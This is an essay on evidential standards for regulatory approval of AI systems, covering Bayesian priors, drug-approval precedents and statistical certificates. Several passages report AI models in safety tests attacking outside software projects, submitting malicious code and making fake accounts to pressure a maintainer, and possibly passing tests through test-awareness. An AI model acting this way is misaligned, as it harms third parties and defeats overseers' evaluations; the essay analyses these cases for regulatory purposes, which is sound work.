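# How Regulators Should Set Evidential Standards for AI Safety Approval

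## How prior belief enters an approval decision

An approval decision is a regulator's choice to permit or refuse the release or use of an AI system. Much as in the licensing of a medicine, a developer submits test results to an official, who judges whether they are good enough. Testing never quite proves that a system is safe, so the official needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. That rule is hard to write because what someone should conclude from a test result depends partly on what they believed beforehand, and people start with very different beliefs about the dangers of AI.

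In a hypothetical case, a regulator has a test that 95 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of dangerous systems pass. Two officials, A and B, review the same new system. Before the test, A thinks the probability that it is dangerous is 1 percent, and B thinks it is 50 percent. They agree about how good the test is, and the law lets them approve the system only if the probability of danger is below 1 percent. A limit of this kind comes from weighing the harm of approving a dangerous system against the harm of refusing a safe one. When the system passes, both officials correctly revise their estimates, but A now puts the probability of danger at about 0.1 percent and approves, while B puts it at about 9.5 percent and refuses.

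The arithmetic is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Safe systems pass the test 95 percent of the time and dangerous ones 10 percent, so a pass is 9.5 times as probable from a safe system. Each pass multiplies the odds of safety by this likelihood ratio. A's odds were 99 to 1 before the test, and a pass raises them to about 940 to 1. B's odds were even and rise to 9.5 to 1, which is one chance of danger in 10.5. A second independent pass takes B to about 90 to 1, still just short of the 99 to 1 that the law requires, so B needs a third. A failure divides the odds of safety by 18, because 5 percent of safe systems fail and 90 percent of dangerous ones do.

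| Probability of danger | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% | 50% |
| After one pass | 0.11% | 9.5% |
| After two passes | 0.011% | 1.1% |
| After three passes | 0.001% | 0.12% |
| After one failure instead | 15% | 95% |

A and B agree on the strength of the evidence, since a pass multiplies the odds by 9.5 for both. *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the use of probability in trials, distinguishes the strength of evidence from the probability of the hypothesis. An item of evidence that raises a hypothesis from 0.1 percent to 35 percent is very strong, although the hypothesis is still more likely false than true. The strength of the evidence also determines how much the starting point matters. With this test and this limit, only those who start below about 9 percent approve after one pass. After three passes, the cutoff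 is about 90 percent.

A single, stronger safety test, with a likelihood ratio of 1,121, would satisfy B. The encyclopedia entry works through evidence of that strength in State v. Boyd, a Minnesota paternity case in which an expert testified that a random man would match the child's genes with a probability of 1 in 1,121. Anyone who began with even a 0.8 percent belief that the defendant was the father had to raise it to about 90 percent.

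Three passes help B only if they are independent, and independence is easy to assume wrongly. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose conviction for murdering her two infant sons was later overturned, a paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death in such a family, 1 in 8,543, to get 1 in 73 million for two. But a family may carry a genetic or environmental risk that makes a second death much more likely after a first. The same could be true of AI test results. If whatever let a dangerous system pass once will let it pass every time, the second and third passes add nothing, and B stays at 9.5 percent.

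A and B cannot easily settle the matter by looking up how often such systems turn out dangerous, because there are few cases of the gravest AI risks to count. In the Clark case, one can at least roughly count how many mothers kill their infants in a year. Alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, lacks both base-rate data and a workable list of the ways a system can fail, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026). The two officials cannot easily defer to someone else either. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus, and capabilities advance faster than the evidence of their effects.

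### The terms, and two choices that look like one

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence in question (A's 1 percent, B's 50 percent), and the posterior is the probability after they update on that evidence using Bayes' rule. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system is safe than if it is dangerous. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines prior and posterior in much the same way in its draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026). But the FDA's priors distribute probability over many possible sizes of a drug's effect, while A and B need one number each.

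A false approval is the approval of a dangerous system, and a false refusal is the refusal of a safe one. A regulator who approves after a single pass falsely approves 10 percent of dangerous systems and falsely refuses 5 percent of safe ones. Requiring three independent passes cuts false approvals to 0.1 percent of dangerous systems but raises false refusals to about 14 percent of safe ones.

Those error rates are the same for every regulator. A and B disagree about the share of passing systems that are dangerous, which also depends on how many dangerous systems are submitted. Inferring from "a tenth of dangerous systems pass" that "a tenth of the systems that pass are dangerous" is what lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The resulting error is small for B, who started at even odds, but for A the inferred share is too high by a factor of more than ninety. The FDA makes the same distinction.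 In a Bayesian analysis, a false positive is a positive conclusion that turns out to be wrong, while the conventional false positive rate is how often a drug with no effect would get a positive conclusion.

The evidential standard is the amount and kind of evidence required for approval. The burden of proof determines which side loses if that standard is not met. A legislature can change either one without changing the other, though people often confuse them. Suppose testing has to end after two passes, with B at 1.1 percent, just above the 1 percent limit. If the burden lies with the developer, the system stays off the market. If it lies with the regulator, who must prove danger to block a release, B has to allow the release on the same evidence. Alternatively, the legislature could leave the burden with the developer and raise the limit to 2 percent, in which case B would approve the system.

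American drug law shows that the burden of proof and the standard of proof can change separately. Andreoletti and Teira recount in *Rules Versus Standards* that the 1962 Act required the manufacturer to apply for approval and bring "substantial evidence" that the drug works, which set both a burden and a rather vague standard. In 1969 a regulation defined the standard as two randomised trials plus a confirmatory one, but left the burden on the manufacturer.

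Approvals also vary in scope. One may cover public release, internal use by the developer before any customer sees the model, or a single application such as driving a car or reading medical scans, and a model could reasonably be approved for one of these uses and refused for another. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release and published the results in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). For internal use, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI lab, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. Priors are easier to agree on for a single application, since anyone can count a driving system's miles and crashes. But *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence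 Regulation* (2026) notes that a label like "healthcare" only helps to identify the questions and cannot answer them for a particular system. It would have the provider supply evidence of what the system can do and the organisation deploying it justify its use in the local setting.

### Where a prior enters without being announced

A and B have at least stated their starting beliefs as numbers that others can challenge. Most officials never do this, and their starting beliefs then influence decisions that look purely technical.

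Prior belief first enters an approval decision in the choice of tests. Someone who finds it far-fetched that a model would attack strangers will not pay for a test of whether it does. AISI ran that test on GPT-6 Astra by giving it a simulated cybersecurity exercise and watching whether it would attack outside software projects that were not part of the task. The model did so more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had good reason to run the test because several AI systems had recently done such things in reality. Before those incidents, the case for spending money on it would have rested on somebody's prior. Scientists also rely on priors when they design experiments. *Practical Bayesian Inference in Neuroscience* describes their practice as "rife with implicit priors", and a trainee may have absorbed a mentor's view of the field.

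A company's interests can also influence how it designs a trial. Andreoletti and Teira describe drug companies that test a new product against a placebo when an effective therapy already exists, or that measure a convenient stand-in for the outcome patients care about. A poor drug can pass such a trial more easily, so a pass has a lower likelihood ratio than it appears to.

Prior belief has even more influence when results are ambiguous. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, AISI (2026) reported, the model submitted malicious code to a real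 software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. At first the researchers could not tell when the model "understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). An official with A's prior will tend to think that a harmless model mistook the real world for part of the exercise, while one with B's prior will think that the model attacks people and finds an excuse.

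Later work makes the lenient reading harder to defend. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If regulators adopted that advice, they would have decided how to interpret this kind of result before seeing the next one, and approval would depend less on the individual official's prior.

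Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Newer models did better in the replays, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains it, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The explanation affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose dangerous systems in the invented case recognise the test and pass it 80 percent of the time instead of 10. The ratio drops from 9.5 to about 1.2, and one pass moves B only from 50 percent to 46. Two officials can therefore disagree about how much weight a pass deserves as well as about the prior, and one who already suspects the system of deceit will tend to start with a higher probability of danger and give a pass less weight.

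In Masnick and Zimmerman's *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, 94 participants said what they expected a study to find before they read the report. Those whose belief the study confirmed rated its methods more highly. The experiment was small and did not concern approvals. Some of this effect is defensible, since a very surprising result is a reason to check the method. But a reader who marks down the evidence because it is surprising, and then weighs what remains against the same prior, counts one belief twice. A physician quoted in *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* objected that a hypothesis in science has no starting probability, but then described two colleagues who read the same trial of statins and disagreed because one had "set a very low pre-test probability in their head".

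Prior belief also affects whether a regulator asks for more data, and so when testing stops. After a failure, A still thinks the system is five times more likely to be safe than dangerous, so A wants a retest. B, now 95 percent sure the system is dangerous, sees no point in one. After a pass, A is ready to stop and B asks for another round. These requests change how strong the recorded result is as evidence, though neither looks like a statement of belief. Suppose an office allows one retest after a failure and files only the final result. If the two attempts are independent, a dangerous system now passes 19 percent of the time and a safe one almost always, and the likelihood ratio of a recorded pass falls from 9.5 to about 5.3. With two retests it falls to 3.7. The FDA guards against this in drug trials by asking companies to write down, before the trial begins, the prior they will use and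 the criterion for success at every point where they may look at the data and stop.

Asking experts for their conclusions may not reveal their priors, because many experts do not update by Bayes' rule. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* reports that when academic psychologists judged a theory from several replication studies, their average answers fitted a cruder method, which takes the midpoint between a prior of 50 percent and the percentage of studies that came out significant. An official who treated safety tests this way would be 75 percent confident in safety after one pass, and no more confident after thirty passes in a row.

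### Three answers

There are three main proposals for how a regulator should handle prior belief. The first is to fix the evidential standard and the procedure before anyone sees the results. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), for example, formalises a requirement as a rule that a developer may enter the market if a measured score exceeds a pre-defined threshold. The second is to have officials state their priors openly and weigh the loss from a false approval against the loss from a false refusal. The third is to decide as a court does, with opposing advocates arguing over the evidence before independent judges, who ask whether the side with the burden of proof has proved its case.

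The proposals differ on four points. The first is whether a neutral prior exists, meaning a starting probability that favours neither side and that all reasonable parties would have to accept. A would call B's 50 percent alarmist, even though it may look even-handed. The second is who should bear the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was for B after two passes. The third is whether a fixed standard would last, since developers may aim at the test and the standard can go out of date as knowledge grows. Its defenders have to show that it would survive both. The fourth is whether tests of AI systems can meet such a standard at all. The invented case assumed pass rates of 95 and 10 percent, but a real regulator would have to establish those figures, and AISI considers it a significantly harder scientific problem to establish whether a model will misbehave than what it can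 do.

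## The case for fixing the evidential standard in advance

Defenders of a fixed evidential standard usually start from drug regulation, which has the longest record with one. Andreoletti and Teira compare two ways of writing a law. "Dogs are not allowed in bars" is a fixed rule, since anyone can tell whether an animal is a dog. "Only good dogs are admitted" requires case-by-case judgement, because someone at the door has to decide what makes a dog good. The fixed rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, since it excludes guide dogs, which would disturb nobody, but not bears.

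Their defence of fixed rules is mainly about the work involved. A fixed rule is hard to write, because the legislator has to work out in advance which tests to rely on, but it is easy to apply. An open criterion such as "no harmful treatments" is easy to write, but officials must then decide for every new drug what counts as harm and how to establish it. A fixed rule saves more work the more similar decisions there are, and the FDA screens dozens of drugs a year by much the same procedure. Companies also benefit from knowing beforehand what evidence they will need, because getting a drug to approval costs them $2.6 billion on average.

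Andreoletti and Teira also think a fixed rule is harder for interested parties to bend. When FDA reviewers disagree about the evidence, the agency may convene a committee of outside experts, who vote on an open question such as whether the drug has a demonstrated benefit. A study of 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011 found that members with financial ties to drug companies tended to favour the applicant, especially when the evidence was ambiguous. In 1999 one such committee voted unanimously for the painkiller Vioxx, which later left the market because it raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Robert Temple, a long-serving FDA official, strongly disliked the idea of judging every drug case by case.

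The committee votes are good evidence that discretion attracts pressure, but weaker evidence that fixed rules lead to better decisions, because Andreoletti and Teira have no separate count of withdrawals for the drugs that went to committee. Those drugs were also the hard cases, and a fixed rule might have done no better on them.

### The two-trial rule

Until 1962, an American manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe. After two years of hearings on misleading claims and high prices, the 1962 Act added a requirement for "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, defined as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The definition does not specify a number of studies. The FDA's *Providing Clinical Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (1998) concludes from the plural "investigations" and a Senate report that Congress generally meant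 at least two studies, "each convincing on its own".

The FDA wanted a second study because a single trial can contain an undetected bias, depend on something peculiar to one hospital, or occasionally rest on invented data. At the usual level of statistical significance, one in 40 trials of a useless drug also comes out positive by chance, and companies run hundreds of trials a year in the hope of submitting the favourable results. Two independent trials of such a drug would both come out positive only once in 1,600 times. The agency warned that an exact repetition of the first trial could repeat its biases. Similarly, passing the same AI safety test three times may be little better evidence than passing it once, because any flaw in the test could affect all three results.

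The FDA always allowed exceptions to its two-trial standard. It accepted a single trial when it was large, well designed and run at several hospitals, and when it showed a benefit, such as longer survival, that would have made a second trial unethical. It also accepted studies of other doses or other stages of a disease in place of the second trial. In 1997 Congress confirmed that one trial with "confirmatory evidence" could be enough. These exceptions then became normal. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed every novel drug approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals were most often based on one study.

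In February 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary and his deputy Vinay Prasad announced in the New England Journal of Medicine that the agency would drop its two-trial default and generally require one pivotal trial. BioPharma Dive reported that they wanted to end the "two-trial dogma". *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former officials criticised how the two leaders had developed and announced the policy. In June the agency issued draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (FDA, 2026), which puts one trial plus confirmatory evidence first. A company can support an ordinary trial with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or it can support a "highly persuasive" trial with early-phase data.

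The draft lowers the number of trials required and replaces much of the counting with judgement. Reviewers are to consider how well the company ran the trial, how serious the disease is, how strong the confirmatory evidence is and whether a second trial would be practicable. Even the significance level may vary with the prior probability that the drug works. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's advice to drug companies, suggests that companies ask the agency for examples of when a looser statistical threshold would be acceptable, which they had less need to do under the old rule.

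Personnel changes have made planning even harder. Makary resigned in May. In July his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, promised to return to conventional ways of announcing policy, but he did so in a private letter to a member of Congress (BioCentury, *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary’s informal policy pronouncements*, 2026). Diamantas then resigned, effective 4 December, according to Bascom and Cooper's *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

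Fewer than 2 percent of the drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2011 were later withdrawn from the market, and Andreoletti and Teira offer this rate as a benchmark for any alternative to the old two-trial rule. They admit that the measure is rough. It counts only the false approvals that somebody noticed and leaves out false refusals. Anyone who wants to copy the rule for AI faces a further difficulty, because the rule concerned whether a drug works, while the withdrawals followed serious adverse reactions. Officials decide separately whether a drug is safe, by weighing its benefits against its risks. The trials inform that decision by producing safety data, but the low withdrawal rate mostly reflects case-by-case judgement about safety.

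### Departures from the agreed test

The FDA's best-known departure from its usual test concerned aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen. The company ran two large trials of the same design and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted they would fail. With later data included, one trial showed slower decline at the high dose and the other did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the positive trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain.

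The agency still approved the drug in June 2021, under a different standard. Aducanumab removed amyloid plaque from patients' brains, and the FDA considered this reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which is enough for accelerated approval under American law. Three committee members resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

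By contrast, according to a member's statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the FDA contradicted its own past guidance on an experimental gene therapy for Huntington's disease and demanded a new trial, which advocates and scientists believed to be unethical.

Supporters of fixed rules can treat both episodes as examples of what happens when officials depart from the rules. A natural reply is that the rules were never very fixed if officials could drop them so easily.

  

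FDA guidance does not bind the agency, and accelerated approval gave it a second lawful route to approval after the first had failed. An AI regulator that wanted developers and the public to rely on a fixed standard would probably have to put it in a statute or formal regulation, and list in advance any alternative tests that could lead to approval.

### Inductive risk

Requiring a second drug trial, like requiring an AI system to pass a safety test more times, reduces false approvals but increases false refusals. More data on the drug cannot settle how to balance these errors, because the right balance depends on how bad each error would be. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk.

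In a classic 1953 paper, Richard Rudner argued that evidence never quite proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas later argued that scientists face the same judgment during a study, when they choose a method, describe ambiguous evidence or interpret their results.

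*The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge, 2020) describes a case in which the choice of rat strain mattered a great deal. Bisphenol A, an ingredient of polycarbonate plastic, has toxic effects because it resembles oestrogen. Many government-funded studies found that it caused cancer. Industry-funded experiments used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen, and they kept finding the chemical harmless.

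The philosopher Gregor Betz proposes that scientists avoid accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and instead report how certain they are and on what assumptions, so that someone else can decide what to do. Regulators cannot pass on the decision in this way, because they are the ones who must approve or reject the system. Waiting for more evidence does not avoid the choice, since the system stays either on or off the market in the meantime.

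### Two arguments for a shared threshold

If evidence alone cannot determine the threshold, each official might set one based on their own view of the stakes. Boulicault and Schroeder (2021), in *Public Trust in Science*, call such thresholds "floating standards" and give two arguments against them.

Torsten Wilholt argues that shared standards help scientists coordinate. Scientists constantly build on results they cannot check for themselves, and an article on one detector of the Large Hadron Collider lists 2,926 authors. If each scientist balanced the two errors in their own way, colleagues would have to work out that person's values before using a result. A convention, such as accepting only results with a p-value of at most 0.05, makes this unnecessary. Boulicault and Schroeder read Wilholt as saying that the convention has to fall within an acceptable range, but that a community's choice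 within that range matters little as long as everyone keeps to it.

Officials A and B share a threshold for the probability of danger and still reach opposite verdicts. To make them agree, the convention would have to apply to the evidence itself, for example by requiring approval of any system that passes three independent tests. A hospital could then know what an approval meant without asking who had signed it. Critics reply that whoever chose the number three must have had some prior in mind.

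Stephen John argues that scientists should use a fixed, high threshold of evidence for public claims. Suppose a scientist is 90 percent sure that an insecticide reduces wild bee populations, and considers that enough to announce it because she thinks losing the bees would be a catastrophe. A farmer who fears losing a harvest might want near-certainty, and so could reasonably distrust the announcement while accepting that the scientist knows far more about bees. Scientists cannot adjust their threshold to every listener, because they do not know who will be listening. If the threshold is high, a claim that meets it will also meet almost every listener's own threshold.

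John's argument supports a demanding standard for publicly stating that an AI system is safe, and an equally demanding one for stating that it is dangerous. For many new systems, the evidence will meet neither standard. A scientist can then say nothing, but a regulator still has to decide whether to approve the system and needs a burden of proof to do so, which John's argument does not supply.

Regulators must also decide whose values the threshold should reflect. Wilholt treats a research community's conventions as an implicit compromise among its members about how serious each type of error is. That may be good enough for physicists who mainly need to rely on one another, but it is less convincing when the people who bear the risk don't belong to such a community. Andrew Schroeder proposes taking the values from democratic procedures instead, since citizens disagree and no threshold can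 reflect all their views.

### Why conventions deserve only provisional trust

On Wilholt's account, the bisphenol A experiments were flawed because the researchers broke a convention of their field in a way that made their preferred result more likely. Ohnesorge accepts this but points out that a company can also profit by following a bad convention.

His example comes from drug testing. A new drug goes through three phases of human trials, and only drugs that appear harmless in the first phase continue. By one estimate, companies leave 95 percent of first-phase results unpublished. Researchers therefore lose evidence of harm, both about the drug tested and about similar molecules, and they underestimate the danger of the next drug. Keeping results private breaks no convention. If all companies had to publish, trials would detect more harms and detect benefits just as well. The current practice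 is therefore worse than mandatory publication, however one weighs the two errors.

Ohnesorge compares such conventions to early thermometers. Nineteenth-century physicists had to base the temperature scale on the expansion of mercury, air or alcohol before they could tell which expanded most evenly. They needed to agree on one, and the agreement let them do the experiments that later showed which was best. On his view, coordination justifies a convention only until someone can test it against alternatives, and scientists should run that test when they can.

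This seems to describe accurately what an AI regulator can gain from a fixed standard at the start, before anyone has compared the candidate tests.

 

An early evidential standard for AI would have much the same status as the mercury temperature scale. Developers and regulators could use it to compare results, and those results could show whether another test would catch more dangerous systems without rejecting more safe ones.

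### A statistical certificate for AI systems

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a fixed standard designed for AI. They object that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to manage risk without giving a number for how much risk is acceptable. They also distrust ordinary benchmarks, citing research in which leading language models switched between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time after minor changes in syntax.

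They take aviation as their model, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours of operation. They report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software certified under the industry's main standard, DO-178. That record depends largely on what counts as a failure, because in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its specification required, and the specification was at fault.

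In the first stage of the proposal, a public authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and an input domain, ε, which is the range of variation the system must tolerate. Levy and Perl insist that engineers cannot derive δ. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will accept in order to get around. In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test to show that the failure rate is no higher than δ. The test needs only the system's outputs, so an outside body can repeat it.

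They illustrate the method with an automatic emergency braking system, whose camera must recognise pedestrians. The authority sets δ at one in a billion per hour of operation and divides this allowance among three causes of failure: glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise in the sensor. Each has a weight ω for how often a car encounters it, and the weighted risks must stay within the total:

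ω₁ × P(failure | glare) + ω₂ × P(failure | scratches) + ω₃ × P(failure | noise) ≤ δ

The developer then proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of pedestrian images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make many altered copies of each image, adding glare, scratches or noise within the limits of ε.
3. Run the copies through the network and record, for each one, its highest confidence in a wrong answer.
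4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and rescale them if they do not. Use the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would win.
5. Average the results over all the images and add a margin for sampling error, using a formula called Hoeffding's inequality. The system passes if the resulting upper bound is no higher than δ.

Levy and Perl call the braking case a proof of concept and give no measured failure rate for a real braking system. Their validation figures come from earlier work on the statistical method. On 300-neuron networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the method's estimates differed from exact calculations by less than 1 percent. The statistical method took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks. In a test on text with random typing errors, the statistical method estimated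 that a model would keep its answer 94.44 and 93.94 percent of the time, and the true figures were 94.61 and 93.84 percent.

These are good results for measuring failures that happen one time in 20, but they provide little evidence about failures that happen one time in a billion. The larger error in the typing test, 0.17 of a percentage point, is 1.7 million times the limit in the braking example. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of ordinary size contains no observations. An estimate that far out depends on the assumed shape of the curve, which the developer can check only nearer the middle.

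The sampling margin causes trouble as well. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of images needed for a margin t at 99 percent confidence is

n = ln(100) / (2t²)

n is about 23,000 for a margin of one in a hundred, and about 2.3 billion billion for a margin of one in a billion, even if the network never fails. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

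They acknowledge other limits. When the system is a language model and the changes are typing errors, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds even if the estimate is accurate. A random sample can miss a narrow set of inputs on which the system fails badly. The certificate does not cover attackers, who look for such inputs, or conditions outside ε. An authority that chooses ε badly will certify compliance with a flawed measure. One can add that the procedure starts from images the network already classifies correctly, so a pedestrian it misses in clear conditions never enters the calculation.

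The proposal is more persuasive as a division of labour. The authority has to state publicly what failure rate it will accept before anyone knows which products would pass, and the developer cannot change that rate afterwards. Setting the rate this way would be useful even with a different statistical test. However, the authority would first have to define failure for a general-purpose model that writes code and runs other programs, whereas people can at least agree on what counts as a failure in a braking system.

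### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Levy and Perl's δ is a risk threshold, a direct limit on how likely some harm may be. Developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, have more often used capability thresholds, which name something a model must not be able to do unless stronger safeguards are in place. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, compares the two. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the probability of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage, while a capability threshold might refer to whether the model can carry out such an attack.

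Koessler and her colleagues considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds refer to the harm people care about. But they thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to base decisions on. They recommended that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to work out capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They thought regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds.

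That was reasonable advice in 2024, but it has a limit that matters more as models improve. A model that cannot carry out an attack is safe in that respect, whatever its inclinations. Once it can, the capability threshold is no longer enough to establish safety, and the regulator needs to know whether the model will attack and whether the safeguards will hold. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra already examined what the model would do with abilities it had.

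The EU AI Act uses an even simpler trigger, placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Officials can check that number without testing the model. Like other fixed rules, though, the threshold will include some large models that are harmless and exclude some smaller ones that are harmful.

### Whether drug approval is a good model for frontier AI

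Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, doubts that its methods would transfer easily to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases licensing at least partly on the results. They describe several ways frontier AI is a poor fit for this system.

Regulators would struggle to define the product. A pill has the same chemical composition in the trial and in the pharmacy, but developers update a model after release and customers connect it to new tools, so the system in use may differ from the one that passed. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after every material update, which is workable for a car's camera but much harder for a model that changes every few weeks.

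Carpenter and Ezell also point to deep uncertainty about the harms. A drug trial can look for known kinds of injury to the human body, but people disagree about which harms from frontier AI to look for, as well as how probable they are. An authority can hardly set a δ for a failure that nobody has described. Responsibility is also divided among those who train a model, those who adapt it and those who deploy it, while a drug usually has one manufacturer that applies for approval and is responsible for the result.

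Their remaining concern is that AI can harm people who never chose to use it, whereas a bad drug mostly injures the people who take it, and a trial exposes only its volunteers. Harm from AI may also come before any approval decision, as when Claude Mythos 5 took actions against real organisations during AISI's exercise in July 2026. A rule that applies only at release would come too late to prevent such harm.

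The economic argument for fixed rules is weaker here for similar reasons. It depends on a regulator making many decisions about similar products, but a regulator of frontier models would make few decisions, about systems that differ from year to year. The argument is stronger for narrow products such as braking systems, which are numerous and alike. Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval for frontier models. They expect that experience with other kinds of AI regulation and better testing methods could overcome some of the difficulties.

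## The case for stating priors and weighing losses

A regulator that requires an AI system to achieve three passes, rather than two or five, needs a reason for that number. Supporters of Bayesian approval would derive it from two figures that the regulator publishes: the probability, before testing, that the system is dangerous, and how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. The derivation is short, and the FDA has proposed letting drug companies use a similar one.

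### Where the 1 percent limit comes from

In the opening example, the law forbids officials A and B to approve a system unless the probability of danger is below 1 percent. Call the probability of danger after testing p. An official who approves the system can expect a loss of p times the cost of a false approval. An official who refuses it can expect a loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a false refusal. Approving has the smaller expected loss when

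p < cost of a false refusal ÷ (cost of a false refusal + cost of a false approval)

The limit depends only on how much worse a false approval is than a false refusal. If it is 99 times worse, the limit is 1 percent. If it is 9 times worse, the limit is 10 percent, and B, who is at 9.5 percent after one pass, approves. If it is 1,000 times worse, the limit falls just below 0.1 percent, and A, who is at 0.106 percent after one pass, has to refuse. Two officials with the same prior and the same test result can therefore disagree because one of them considers a false approval worse, relative to a false refusal, than the other does.

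In odds, the rule is to approve when

likelihood ratio > loss ratio × prior odds of danger

With even odds of danger and a loss ratio of 9, B wants evidence with a likelihood ratio above 9. An official who puts the odds of danger at only 1 to 11, but the loss ratio at 99, wants the same evidence, so nobody could tell the two officials apart by the tests they ask for. Officials have good reason to state the odds and the loss ratio separately, because B might change position on learning how rarely such systems turn out dangerous, while the other official would need an argument about how bad the harm would be.

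The same arithmetic shows when more testing is worthwhile. Suppose a false refusal causes a loss of one unit and a false approval a loss of 99. If B refuses without testing, the expected loss is half a unit, because B thinks the system has a 50% chance of being safe. A single test would not help, because B would refuse even if the system passed. But if B plans three independent tests and approves only if the system passes all three, the expected loss falls to about 0.12 units. The three tests are therefore worth running if their total cost is less than about 0.38 units.

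The method becomes less reliable as the losses grow. If a false approval were a million times worse, B would need seven independent passes. But if 1 percent of dangerous systems recognise the test and always pass it, while the overall pass rate for dangerous systems stays at 10 percent, no number of consecutive passes brings the probability of danger for B below about 1.2 percent. The system could not meet even the original 1 percent limit. When the losses are extreme, the verdict depends mostly on rare test failures, which are hard to measure.

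### The prior inside a fixed rule

Supporters of stated priors use this arithmetic against fixed standards. Suppose a legislature avoids all talk of prior belief and enacts a rule that one pass is enough. At a loss ratio of 99, an official should approve after one pass only if 9.5 times the prior odds of safety exceeds 99. The prior odds must therefore be above about 10.4 to 1, which means a prior for danger below about 8.8 percent. The rule gives the verdicts of someone with such a prior, although nobody stated it or had to defend it. (The prior must also be above about 0.06 percent, since anyone less worried than that would approve the system even after a failure.)

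The table shows the range of priors for danger that fits each rule. Someone with a prior in that range would approve after the number of passes the rule requires, but not after one fewer. The top row's range includes everyone for whom one pass is enough.

| Passes required | False approval 9 times worse | 99 times worse | 999 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | below 51% | below 8.8% | below 0.94% |
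| Two | 51% to 91% | 8.8% to 48% | 0.94% to 8.3% |
| Three | 91% to 99% | 48% to 90% | 8.3% to 46% |

At a loss ratio of 99, requiring three passes is right for someone who already thinks danger is at least about as likely as safety, though a legislature might think of the requirement as ordinary caution.

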